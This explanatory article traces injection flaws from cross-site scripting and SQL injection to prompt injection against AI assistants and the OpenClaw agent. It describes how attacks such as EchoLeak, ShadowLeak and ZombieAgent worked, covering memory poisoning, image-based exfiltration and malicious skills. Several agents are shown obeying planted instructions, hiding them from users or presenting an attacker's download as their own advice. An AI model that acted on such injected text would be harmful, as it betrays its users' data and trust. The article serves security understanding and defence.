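In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser as if it came from a website the visitor trusts. The CERT Coordination Center, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published an advisory about it with several US government agencies on 2 February 2000. Operators of discussion sites already knew that a user could post a message containing a script, and most blocked such messages. CERT warned that the operators of many other sites had overlooked a second route. An attacker can put a script into a link, and when someone clicks it, their browser sends the script to the site. If the site repeats the text of the request on the page, for example in a message such as "no results for...", the browser runs the script. The script can read what the person types into the site's forms, or change the site's cookies.

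CERT had received no reports of attacks when it published the advisory, and some readers were not worried. Shockro forwarded it to the security mailing list Bugtraq that night and asked whether there was anything seriously harmful about it (*Fwd*, 2000). Two days later, Hollebeek wrote to the same list to correct errors in press coverage, starting with the idea that cross-site scripting was a single bug (*recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, 2000). As with SQL injection, each site had its own instances, and its own developers had to fix them.

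Many developers tried to filter out dangerous text. CERT had warned in the advisory that removing dangerous characters from the input would leave several risks unaddressed. Attackers can put code on a page without script tags, and a browser can interpret the same characters differently depending on the character set it uses for the page. Even a filter aimed at one exact tag can fail. If it deletes every `<script>` it finds in a single pass, an attacker can write `<scr<script>ipt>`, and deleting the complete tag in the middle joins the pieces on either side into a new one. The developer can fix that mistake, but the filter still fails if it misses any other spelling that a browser accepts.

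CERT recommended that developers specify which characters are allowed, and check the text when the program generates the page. The more lasting solution was to encode the text at that point, so that the browser displays a character such as `<` instead of treating it as the start of a tag. Wenz (2025), in *Awareness for Web Security*, notes that popular web frameworks such as React, Angular and Vue have this protection built in. With these frameworks, developers normally do not have to remember to encode each field, though they can bypass the protection.

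Browser makers added further defences. A Content Security Policy lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run, so the browser can refuse an injected script even if the page contains it. Wenz says this makes the flaw very difficult or impossible to exploit but does not remove it. Trusted Types restricts the functions that turn plain text into active page content. Firefox did not yet support it by default when Wenz wrote in late 2025.

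Tools have changed in a similar way for SQL injection, and many developers now use libraries that write the database commands for them, such as Hibernate and Entity Framework Core. Wenz says these make SQL injection much more difficult, and thinks the flaw is far less widespread than in the 1990s and 2000s. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and nobody has measured how much each defence contributed to the decline. His view fits how the defences work, since a parameterised query is safe whatever the visitor types, while a filter has to be right for every field and every spelling. Cross-site scripting is harder to eliminate because a web page mixes the site's code and visitors' words in a single text, and those words can appear in many different places.

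### The current numbers

Both classes of flaw are still among the most frequently reported. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that MITRE based the list on 39,080 CVE records. SQL injection was first in MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25* (2011). By August 2026, the vulnerability database behind GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command* had 28,971 records of SQL injection.

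Few of these flaws are known to have led to attacks. For the 2025 list, MITRE counted seven cross-site scripting flaws and four SQL injection flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. However, CVE records mostly describe products that many organisations install. A flaw in one company's own website seldom gets a record, so most of the sites that attackers altered in 2008 would not appear in these counts.

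The number of records also depends on how many people are looking, and both kinds of flaw are easy to look for. Scanners can test for them automatically, and researchers know to try a quotation mark in the search box of an unfamiliar web application. A new instance can therefore be found within days of release, even though the class is 28 years old and developers are still adding to it.

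## Prompt injection, 2022 to 2026

Developers create prompt injection flaws much as they create SQL injection flaws, by joining their own commands to text that a stranger wrote, but they send the result to a language model instead of a database. Forristal published a fix for SQL injection along with the flaw, but nobody has found one for prompt injection. Since 2022, researchers have been going through products one feature at a time to find where a stranger's text can get in and how data can get out.

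### How a document becomes an instruction

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison described a translation service built on a language model. The program takes a fixed instruction to translate the text below into French, adds whatever the customer typed, and sends both to the model as a single passage. If the customer types a request to do something else, the model may well follow it. Willison noted that OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 led developers to combine instructions and customer text in this way.

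AI companies now put markers around each part of the input to show where it came from, and train their models to give some sources priority. The markers help, but they are part of the same stream of text, and the model has to learn what they mean. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on how a passage is written than on how it is marked, according to Willison, who has followed prompt injection on his blog. Attacks written in the style of a model's own private reasoning were especially effective. Rewriting them in a different style with the same meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

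### The first report and the name

In *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), Jeremy McHugh, who runs the AI security company Preamble, traces prompt injection to January 2022, when OpenAI released its InstructGPT models. OpenAI had trained these models with human feedback to follow instructions. Earlier models only continued a text, so an attacker had no instructions to override.

In early May 2022, Preamble's staff discovered that a user's message could override the instructions they had given GPT-3, for example changing the result of a simple classification task. The discovery came three to four months after InstructGPT's release. They told OpenAI on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble called the flaw "command injection" and applied for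 patents on a method of marking text as trusted or untrusted, but did not publish the finding at the time.

Riley Goodside published similar examples on Twitter on 11 September, just over four months after Preamble's report, and they still worked on GPT-3. Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" the next day because it resembled SQL injection. Preamble made its report public on 22 September. The company sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in having been first, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events.

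Publication set many more people to work. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon made it post absurd statements and reveal its instructions. Others tested defences that resembled those against SQL injection:

- Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks, in a strict format. Brian Mastenbrook found text that got around it.
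- Some people suggested asking a second model whether an attack had taken place. Marco Buono showed that the attacker's text could address the second model too.
- One of OpenAI's models already accepted the instruction and the input in separate fields. Instructions in the input field still worked on it.

Willison had hoped for something like a parameterised query, which would keep instructions separate from data. Four days after naming the flaw, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

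### Instructions in other people's documents

Until February 2023, the attacker had been the person typing. That month, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an indirect prompt injection, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules. An attack could now come from anything the model might read.

Later tests confirmed that the problem was general. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, includes a benchmark of 1,054 cases on 30 AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). An agent running on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in about a quarter of cases.

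Meanwhile, AI companies kept expanding what models could take in. According to Preamble, models gained web browsing and plug-ins in 2023 and could process images and audio directly in 2024. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. OWASP put prompt injection first in its new list of risks for language model applications in 2023, about a year after Willison named it. Injection took more than eleven years to reach the top of OWASP's list for web applications.

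### The search for ways out

Prompt injection can be used to steal a user's data only when an AI system has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information to the attacker. An assistant needs the first two to be useful, so researchers and AI companies have concentrated on the third. An injected model that cannot send information out can still mislead its user.

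Images are a common way out. A chat window loads an image from a web address automatically, and the address itself can contain stolen text, which the attacker's server then records. Many companies responded by allowing connections only to a list of approved sites. Researchers therefore examined the lists for a site that would store or forward whatever it received, and Willison recorded several:

- In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor showed that the default list in Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, included a public service for logging web requests.
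- In January 2026, the email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google site that also hosts forms, and the forms saved what the model sent.
- In the same month, PromptArmor found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could reach Anthropic's own servers. An attacker could have it upload the victim's files there, into the attacker's account.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's emails and documents. It searches the user's mail and files and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and an email from outside the company can be among them. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security discovered that one such email could make Copilot send out internal data without the victim clicking on anything, which is called a zero-click attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it got past four safeguards:

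1. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers wrote the email as an ordinary business request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
3. A link still needs a click. The researchers used an image instead, which the program loaded by itself.
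4. The program accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it carried the data to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

Two of the four failures were ordinary software mistakes that Microsoft could correct. The link filter missed one spelling, as many filters against cross-site scripting do, and the approved list contained a site that would forward data anywhere. Microsoft could improve the classifier too, but a classifier has to recognise every harmful request among the many legitimate ones an office worker might receive.

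Aim reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system, but it is more precisely the first known demonstration of such theft, since Microsoft knew of no customer who had suffered an attack.

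### Connected apps and memory

OpenAI added Connectors to ChatGPT in early 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT "0-Click" Connectors Vulnerability*. The feature links a user's account to services such as Google Drive. In August, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference that a single shared document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT leak data from the victim's Google Drive.

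The security company Radware had found a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent introduced in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk*, 2025). Radware sent an email with nearly invisible instructions, which the agent read while working through the victim's Gmail. Radware reported the attack, known as ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August (ThaiCERT, *ShadowLeak*, 2025). The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. Radware used Gmail because it was popular, but noted that any connector that brings text into the agent could be used for the attack, The Record reported.

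OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opened, so that attackers could no longer make it add stolen data to them. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around the new rule. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplies a separate address for each letter and digit in advance, and ChatGPT spells out the data by opening them in order. Radware also found a way to exploit ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between chats. OpenAI had barred a chat from using memory after it used connectors, but a chat could still use memory first and connectors afterwards. A malicious file could therefore leave instructions in memory that made ChatGPT leak data in every later conversation. OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

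Almost ten months after Radware's report, Willison described Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, which used the same letter-by-letter method. Anthropic let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. Paul used the exception to extract the user's name, home city and employer through his website. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing the exception.

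Other researchers have studied attacks on memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied false memories that an attacker plants in one session to influence later ones. Vaughan (2026) summarises *Bad Memory*, a paper by Gadgil and colleagues at the University of Washington, who tested two coding agents with four models. The most capable models refused to carry out malicious instructions in their memory files but left them there for the next session, so one refusal is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

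*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a hidden outside connection from the part of ChatGPT that runs code, which OpenAI keeps isolated from the internet. OpenAI closed the connection on 20 February 2026. In September 2026 Check Point published a second flaw, which let data pass between different customers' accounts. ChatGPT runs each customer's code in a separate container, but all the containers fetched software from one internal store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach notes to items in the store, and any other container could read them. An attacker could use a prompt or a shared conversation to get a victim's ChatGPT to read instructions in the notes and post the victim's Gmail data as a reply. OpenAI shut down the store.

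### Browser agents and July 2026

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages for its user. In late April 2026 the security company LayerX discovered that another extension could send it commands. Anthropic then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click that starts a task came from a person, so another extension could forge the click. Three of the nine tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar.

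By default the user has to approve the action, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the 7 July version and found the same code. There was no patch by 14 July, 54 days after the report. Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, which is debatable because the attacker only triggers a prompt that Anthropic wrote. The flaw is in the code, and Manifold thought a one-line change would fix it.

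This was the first of four attacks on AI agents that different teams published within about ten days, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* on 20 July. The others involved ChatGPT's connectors, memory poisoning and browser extensions, according to a summary by the security company Adversa AI. Also in July, researchers from Seoul National University, Largosoft and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published attacks on several browser agents that number the elements of a web page in a predictable order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the flaws, the news site Forkast reported. OpenAI's Atlas browser was immune because it labels elements at random. One defence against these attacks reduced the agents' usefulness by 36.5%.

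### How long each discovery took

| Product | Release | Finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | Preamble's report, 3 May 2022 | 3 to 4 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | In wide use by mid-2024 | EchoLeak, January 2025 | At least 6 months |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | February 2025 | ShadowLeak, reported 18 June 2025 | About 4 months |
| ChatGPT Connectors | Early 2025 | Zenity's attack, public by 6 August 2025 | About half a year |
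| Gemini CLI | 25 June 2025 | Tracebit's report, 27 June 2025 | 2 days |
| Claude Cowork | About 12 January 2026 | PromptArmor's attack, public by 14 January 2026 | Days |

These dates are not fully comparable because some findings are dated by a private report and others by publication. Release dates are also uncertain. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the general release of Connectors to December 2025, after a beta period, which would mean Radware found the flaws before general release. The table includes only products on which someone has published an attack.

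The time needed to find flaws has fallen from months to days for some new products, probably because researchers now know what to look for. They check which outside text the model reads, which private data it can reach, and how information can leave the system. Flaws in Copilot and Deep Research took longer to find than those in Gemini CLI, although this type of flaw was well known by then. Copilot's may have taken longer partly because researchers had to get past four safeguards.

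Known flaws also recur in new products. In March 2026, PromptArmor reported that Cortex, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, followed instructions at the bottom of a project's README file. Its permission check then missed a malicious command, much as Gemini CLI's had eight months earlier.

Sometimes the maker already knew about the flaw. Google's bug bounty page for Antigravity listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue, which made it ineligible for a reward. Anthropic said it had already identified the link exception that Paul used, and OpenAI said it had already identified the first flaw that Check Point reported. For these flaws, the time to publication is a poor measure of how hard they were to find.

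Each new connection exposes an assistant to prompt injection again because it adds routes for an attack. An assistant that reads three kinds of outside text and has two ways to send data out has six routes to defend. A fourth kind of text adds two more, even if the model hasn't changed. Memory also lets an attacker combine text read in one conversation with a way to send data out in another.

Attackers have made less use of prompt injection than researchers have. Adnan Khan privately reported that a message to the project behind Cline, a coding tool, could hijack the AI that sorted its incoming reports and eventually expose the keys for publishing new versions. Cline did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version that installed another agent, OpenClaw, but did nothing worse. Microsoft (2026) observed many real attempts to plant product recommendations in assistants'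 memory through links that fill in a prompt. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026), a threat intelligence specialist said attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely.

But the supply of malicious components is growing. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 software components and found prompt injection or similar tampering in 26% of the agent skills it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Agent skills are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. Criminals took more than nine years to use SQL injection on a large scale, and prompt injection has been public for only four years.

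### Why there is no parameterised prompt

The case that the flaw is inherent now has a mathematical form. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models built like today's. It has three parts:

- A model turns all its input into the same kind of numerical representation, from which nobody can reliably recover who wrote what.
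- Attention, the mechanism by which each part of the input influences the others, lets untrusted text affect the computation that decides what the model does.
- Training uses a finite number of examples, and there is no limit to the ways of wording one instruction.

The proof rules out perfect prevention but does not show how often attacks must succeed, and it would not apply to a model with separate channels for instructions and data. The proof puts prompt injection in the same category as buffer overflows, which engineers contained only after decades of layered defences and a move to safer programming languages.

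Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separation would be enough. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and claims, without any hidden instruction, that the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignores such claims will reject genuine approvals, and one that believes them will accept false ones. They argue, informally, that no fixed policy can block every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests.

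To test current defences, the researchers wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, that clause claimed an authority that the user had not given. Two widely used detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then told an agent only to summarise the emails. The standard model replied to 54% of the emails claiming authority, and a version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88%. In another experiment, an attacking program that kept adjusting the apparent context succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

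Their argument depends on the agent being unable to check a claim when it decides. If a separate program looked up refund approvals in the finance department's records, a false claim of approval in an email would not work. But a developer would have to build such a check for every kind of claim that matters, and people want agents partly to handle cases that nobody planned for.

The comparison with SQL injection also fails here, because a database running a parameterised query never acts on the meaning of a visitor's text, whereas an agent has to act on the meaning of what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also treats separation as an open problem, and as insufficient by itself even if solved. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* reports that OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and said it is "unlikely to ever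 be fully solved".

### Limiting what an injected model can do

Training has nevertheless made attacks much harder. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison, who discussed the results in June 2026, thought they matched what he had seen of recent models, but he would still not rely on this resistance where an attack could do irreversible damage.

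Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two automated tools to attack a small model and then retrained it on the successful attacks. New attacks succeeded up to 47.5% of the time against the version trained on 7,132 attacks and up to 27.5% of the time against the version trained on 4,282, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The test had only 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had worked on them, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The larger collection probably contained many rewordings of a few techniques. When the researchers rewarded new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept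 rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks.

Anthropic added a second model to Claude Code, its coding agent, to review each action before it runs. In an outside evaluation of this "auto mode", none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans from 14 August 2026. Thirteen days later, Willison wrote about an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that reportedly worked 80% of the time. Rehberger got Claude to unpack an archive containing a file that ran automatically when Claude used an ordinary program. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but the reviewing model blocked the attempt. Claude never followed a hidden instruction, so this was arguably not a prompt injection, and a check for injected instructions would not have prevented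 it.

Rehberger and Willison both recommend running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys in reach. These restrictions hold whatever the model has read. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, uses this approach for the third part of Willison's trifecta by limiting outbound requests that could carry data away. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers, and the mode makes ChatGPT less useful. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone. Willison welcomed the mode but concluded from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect users from a determined attacker.

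## OpenClaw, an agent that spread in weeks

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. A language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI decides how to act on each message the owner sends. The agent can read the owner's files and messages, browse the web, and write and run code. Its code and security notices are public, so researchers could count its flaws while it grew from one programmer's experiment into the most popular project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

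A project's popularity on GitHub is measured by its number of stars, which users give to projects they want to bookmark. GitHub's security notices, called advisories, normally describe one flaw each and list the versions it affects. A project can publish an advisory without requesting a CVE record.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts of OpenClaw that matter for security. An adapter for each messaging platform receives messages and checks who sent them. A server called the gateway connects the other parts. Another component compares commands with a list of allowed ones before running them on the owner's machine. Owners can also install skills, often from the project's public marketplace, ClawHub. OpenClaw puts a skill's instructions directly into the model's input.

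### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, publishes the first version as Warelay |
| 2 January 2026 | The project becomes Clawdbot |
| 27 to 30 January | It becomes Moltbot and then OpenClaw, as its popularity surges |
| 31 January | The project publishes its first advisories |
| Mid-February | It reaches 200,000 stars |
| 10 March | It is GitHub's most-starred project and has 255 advisories |
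| 15 May | It has 602 advisories |
| 30 August | The project releases version 2.0 |
| 21 September | It reports the results of an outside security audit |

The security company DepthFirst discovered the first serious flaw in late January, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. OpenClaw accepted the address of its gateway from a web link, connected without asking, and sent the token that proved the owner's identity. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and, if the owner clicked it once, get the token and control of the agent. The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, whose number roughly matches its release date.

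Jerry Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) dates the CVE record to 1 February, 69 days after the first release. Clark and colleagues found a median of 110 days for mass-market software. DepthFirst discovered the flaw about two months after the release, but within days of the surge in popularity.

### Malicious skills

Attackers could attack users through ClawHub without finding any flaw in OpenClaw's code. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill called yahoofinance, which was advertised as fetching stock prices but had no financial functions. Its instructions listed another program as a prerequisite, with a download for Windows users and a command for Mac users to paste. Both led to the attacker's software. The model could not distinguish a stranger's skill from the owner's instructions, so it presented the request to the user as its own advice. The user then ran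 the program directly, bypassing OpenClaw's checks on commands. The skill's files contained no malicious program for a scanner to find.

In *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, written for IBM, Ristig and Hill (2026) report that attackers uploaded over 1,100 malicious skills in a campaign called ClawHavoc, and that several were among the most-downloaded packages on ClawHub. The campaign came to light in early 2026, so criminals were exploiting the marketplace within weeks or months after it became popular, compared with more than nine years for SQL injection. They probably moved faster because fake downloads were an old trick that they could reuse in a new place.

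Radical Notion, a site that compiles vulnerability data, lists 680 CVE records for OpenClaw and related products, none of them in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Attackers may still have used some of these flaws, since nobody has to report an attack on a private computer.

### Exposed installations

The gateway is meant for the owner, but many owners left theirs reachable from the internet. In February the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed installations, and attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of them, according to Hacker Noob Tips' *Is OpenClaw really a dumpster fire*. In April, when the security company Cyera disclosed another four serious flaws, about 245,000 servers were exposed (clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026)). By August the reported number was over 500,000, with more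 than 15,000 directly open to known attacks, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

On these figures, the share of installations that attackers could easily take over fell from 32% to about 3%, which may be because owners installed the fixes. But the scans may have used different methods, and none counted installations that couldn't be reached from the internet.

One widely repeated figure, 63%, is unreliable because sources disagree about what it measures. Hacker Noob Tips gives it as the share of installations that were vulnerable. Firecrawl, a software company, gives it as the share open to remote attack, from a scan by a different company. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, in *Популярний ШІ може розкрити паролі і листування*, which cites Ars Technica, gives it as the share with no authentication. These may be separate measurements, but more likely the meaning changed as people copied the number.

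### Ordinary flaws and flaws specific to language models

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories published by 15 April by the part of the system they affected.

| Part of the system | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 |
| Messaging channels | 119 |
| Rules for allowed commands | 77 |
| Tools the agent can use | 69 |
| Sandbox | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 |
| Model's input | 11 |
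| Other | 6 |

Most are ordinary software flaws, such as missing authentication, command execution and leaked keys. In 13 early cases, an adapter decided whom to trust by a name that the sender could change. If an owner allowed messages from "alice" on the chat service Nextcloud Talk, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the agent orders. The Telegram adapter had the same flaw, and the project's automatic tests had confirmed that matching by username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that such messages were blocked.

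Command filters failed much as the filters against SQL injection had. OpenClaw let the agent run the sorting program `sort` without approval, but blocked its `--compress-program` option, which can start another program. `sort` also accepts shortened options, so an attacker could write `--compress-prog` and get past the filter. This flaw was rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

The 11 advisories about the model's input describe places where OpenClaw copied outside text into that input without accounting for instructions the text might contain. For example, it included the name of the folder it was running in, so an attacker could hide instructions in a folder name. The fix removes line breaks and invisible characters from the name. An instruction in plain words on one line would presumably still reach the model.

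Some flaws involve both kinds of weakness. In February the project fixed one that let outsiders write text into OpenClaw's log files. The agent reads those logs when troubleshooting, so a missing check in the code made prompt injection possible. ClawJacked let an attacker control the agent without tricking the model, although Ristig and Hill present it as indirect prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), a malicious web page connected to the gateway on the visitor's own computer, guessed the password without any limit on attempts, and registered itself as a trusted device.

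Ordinary flaws also came first in the public record. Gamblin's tracker lists five CVE records published between 1 and 6 February, covering the stolen token, two ways to inject commands, a way to read local files, and a way to run commands without logging in. The first two records for prompt injection followed on 19 February. Researchers already knew how to look for ordinary flaws in source code.

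But the publication dates exaggerate the gap. One of the prompt injection flaws, in which a Slack channel's description could carry instructions, has the next CVE number after a command flaw published on 2 February, which suggests that both numbers were reserved at about the same time. Cisco had reported on 28 January that a third-party skill used prompt injection and sent out data. Prompt injection had been publicly known as a class of flaw since 2022.

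The advisories also undercount behavioural flaws, such as a model's willingness to obey a malicious email, and the project did not accept reports that amounted to "the agent runs commands". *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) therefore studied Reddit discussions and GitHub issues, and found configuration mistakes and unexpected agent behaviour that controlled tests often miss. The 2.3% share for the model's input is a poor measure of how often prompt injection succeeds.

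Although most of the flaws were of familiar kinds, a developer who had run standard code scanners before release would have missed most of them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports a test of two widely used scanners on 217 advisories published from April onwards. One flagged 22% and the other 14%, and together they caught 31%. With added rules based on OpenClaw's earlier advisories, they reached 67% and 75%. The scoring was generous because any warning in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection.

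### Weak software or sudden attention

So many advisories may have appeared in so little time because the software was unusually weak, or because a great many people started examining it at once. The table compares the pace of publication with the number of stars. The first two rows come from Suwansathit and colleagues, and the later totals come from three other counts.

| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Per day | Total | Stars near the end |
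|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | 73 | 200,000 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | 223 | 247,000 |
| 1 to 10 March | 32 | 3.2 | 255 | |
| 11 March to 15 April | 215 | 6.0 | 470 | 347,000 |
| 16 to 30 April | 65 | 4.3 | 535 | |
| 1 to 15 May | 67 | 4.5 | 602 | |

The dates support the second explanation. The project published no advisories in its first two months, even though some of the flaws already existed. One flaw, which let an attacker load their own code, was present from version 2026.1.5 until 2026.2.14, about 40 days. Stars grew fastest up to mid-February, with growth then slowing to about 3,000 a day, and advisories peaked in the second half of February. One would expect a delay of a week or two if popularity drew in researchers, who then needed time to find and report flaws.

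OpenClaw's flaws also drew attention for more than one reason. Steinberger, writing for OpenClaw, called every CVE record against the project "a career trophy". AI tools had also made it easier to search for flaws. In mid-February, Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's AI system had found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks, and that very few people had been auditing the code. His company sells such searches, so he had a reason to emphasize the lack of auditing.

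There is also good evidence that the software was weak. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the developers wrote each adapter separately, without a shared way to check identities, so they repeated the same mistake many times. Suwansathit and colleagues also found that fixes often deleted an unsafe option, which means a safe version had been available from the start. The code also grew quickly. Fort counted 3,400 proposed changes waiting for review, and a maintainer told GitHub that many first-time contributors whose changes were accepted were not developers (GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it*). Firecrawl cites a January audit that found 512 flaws, but that number may include many false alarms. Of the 1,309 reports the project received between 10 January and 30 April, it rejected 746 as invalid.

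TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a rough comparison. It has been public since 2015 and is also very popular. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 421 advisories for TensorFlow in GitHub's reviewed database and 629 for OpenClaw, the most of any project. OpenClaw reached its total in eight months. However, advisories for all projects rose in 2026, to 10,492 by 23 September, from fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. Part of OpenClaw's total therefore reflects a general increase in searching or reporting.

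Publication dates cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the number of flaws found each week depends on both how many exist and how hard people look. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and searchers find 1% of the remaining ones each week. They would find ten in the first week, as would searchers who find 5% a week in a program with 200 flaws. If effort stays constant and nobody adds new flaws, the weekly number would halve after about 14 weeks in the program with 200 flaws and after about 69 weeks in the one with 1,000.

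Neither condition held for OpenClaw. Its developers changed the code constantly, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent searching. Stars are a poor substitute for that number, because someone can star a project without installing it. Advisory dates also depend on how fast the maintainers work. They published the 150 advisories in late February while they were still adding fixes for the first 73. A better test would apply the same search effort to a similar but obscure agent.

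My best reading of the dates has to be a modest one: the flaws were already numerous, and popularity determined when people found them.

 The size of the stock remains unknown.

### The project's response and the pace since May

The maintainers fixed individual flaws quickly, releasing a fix for ClawJacked within 24 hours of the report. They also moved functions out of the core program into plug-ins, added automatic checks on new code, and wrote a trust model that defines what counts as a flaw. Under this model, each agent serves one trusted person, anyone that person shares the agent with gets the same access it has, and installed plug-ins are trusted. The model helps maintainers reject bad reports, but it lowers the number of advisories because some dangerous behaviour now counts as intended.

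Steinberger applied the same reasoning to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access to the system. The sandbox is still off by default in version 2.0.

OpenClaw brought in the malware-scanning service VirusTotal for skills on ClawHub, and later added checks by NVIDIA and Tencent. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. The security company Trail of Bits also reported getting past ClawHub's detector.

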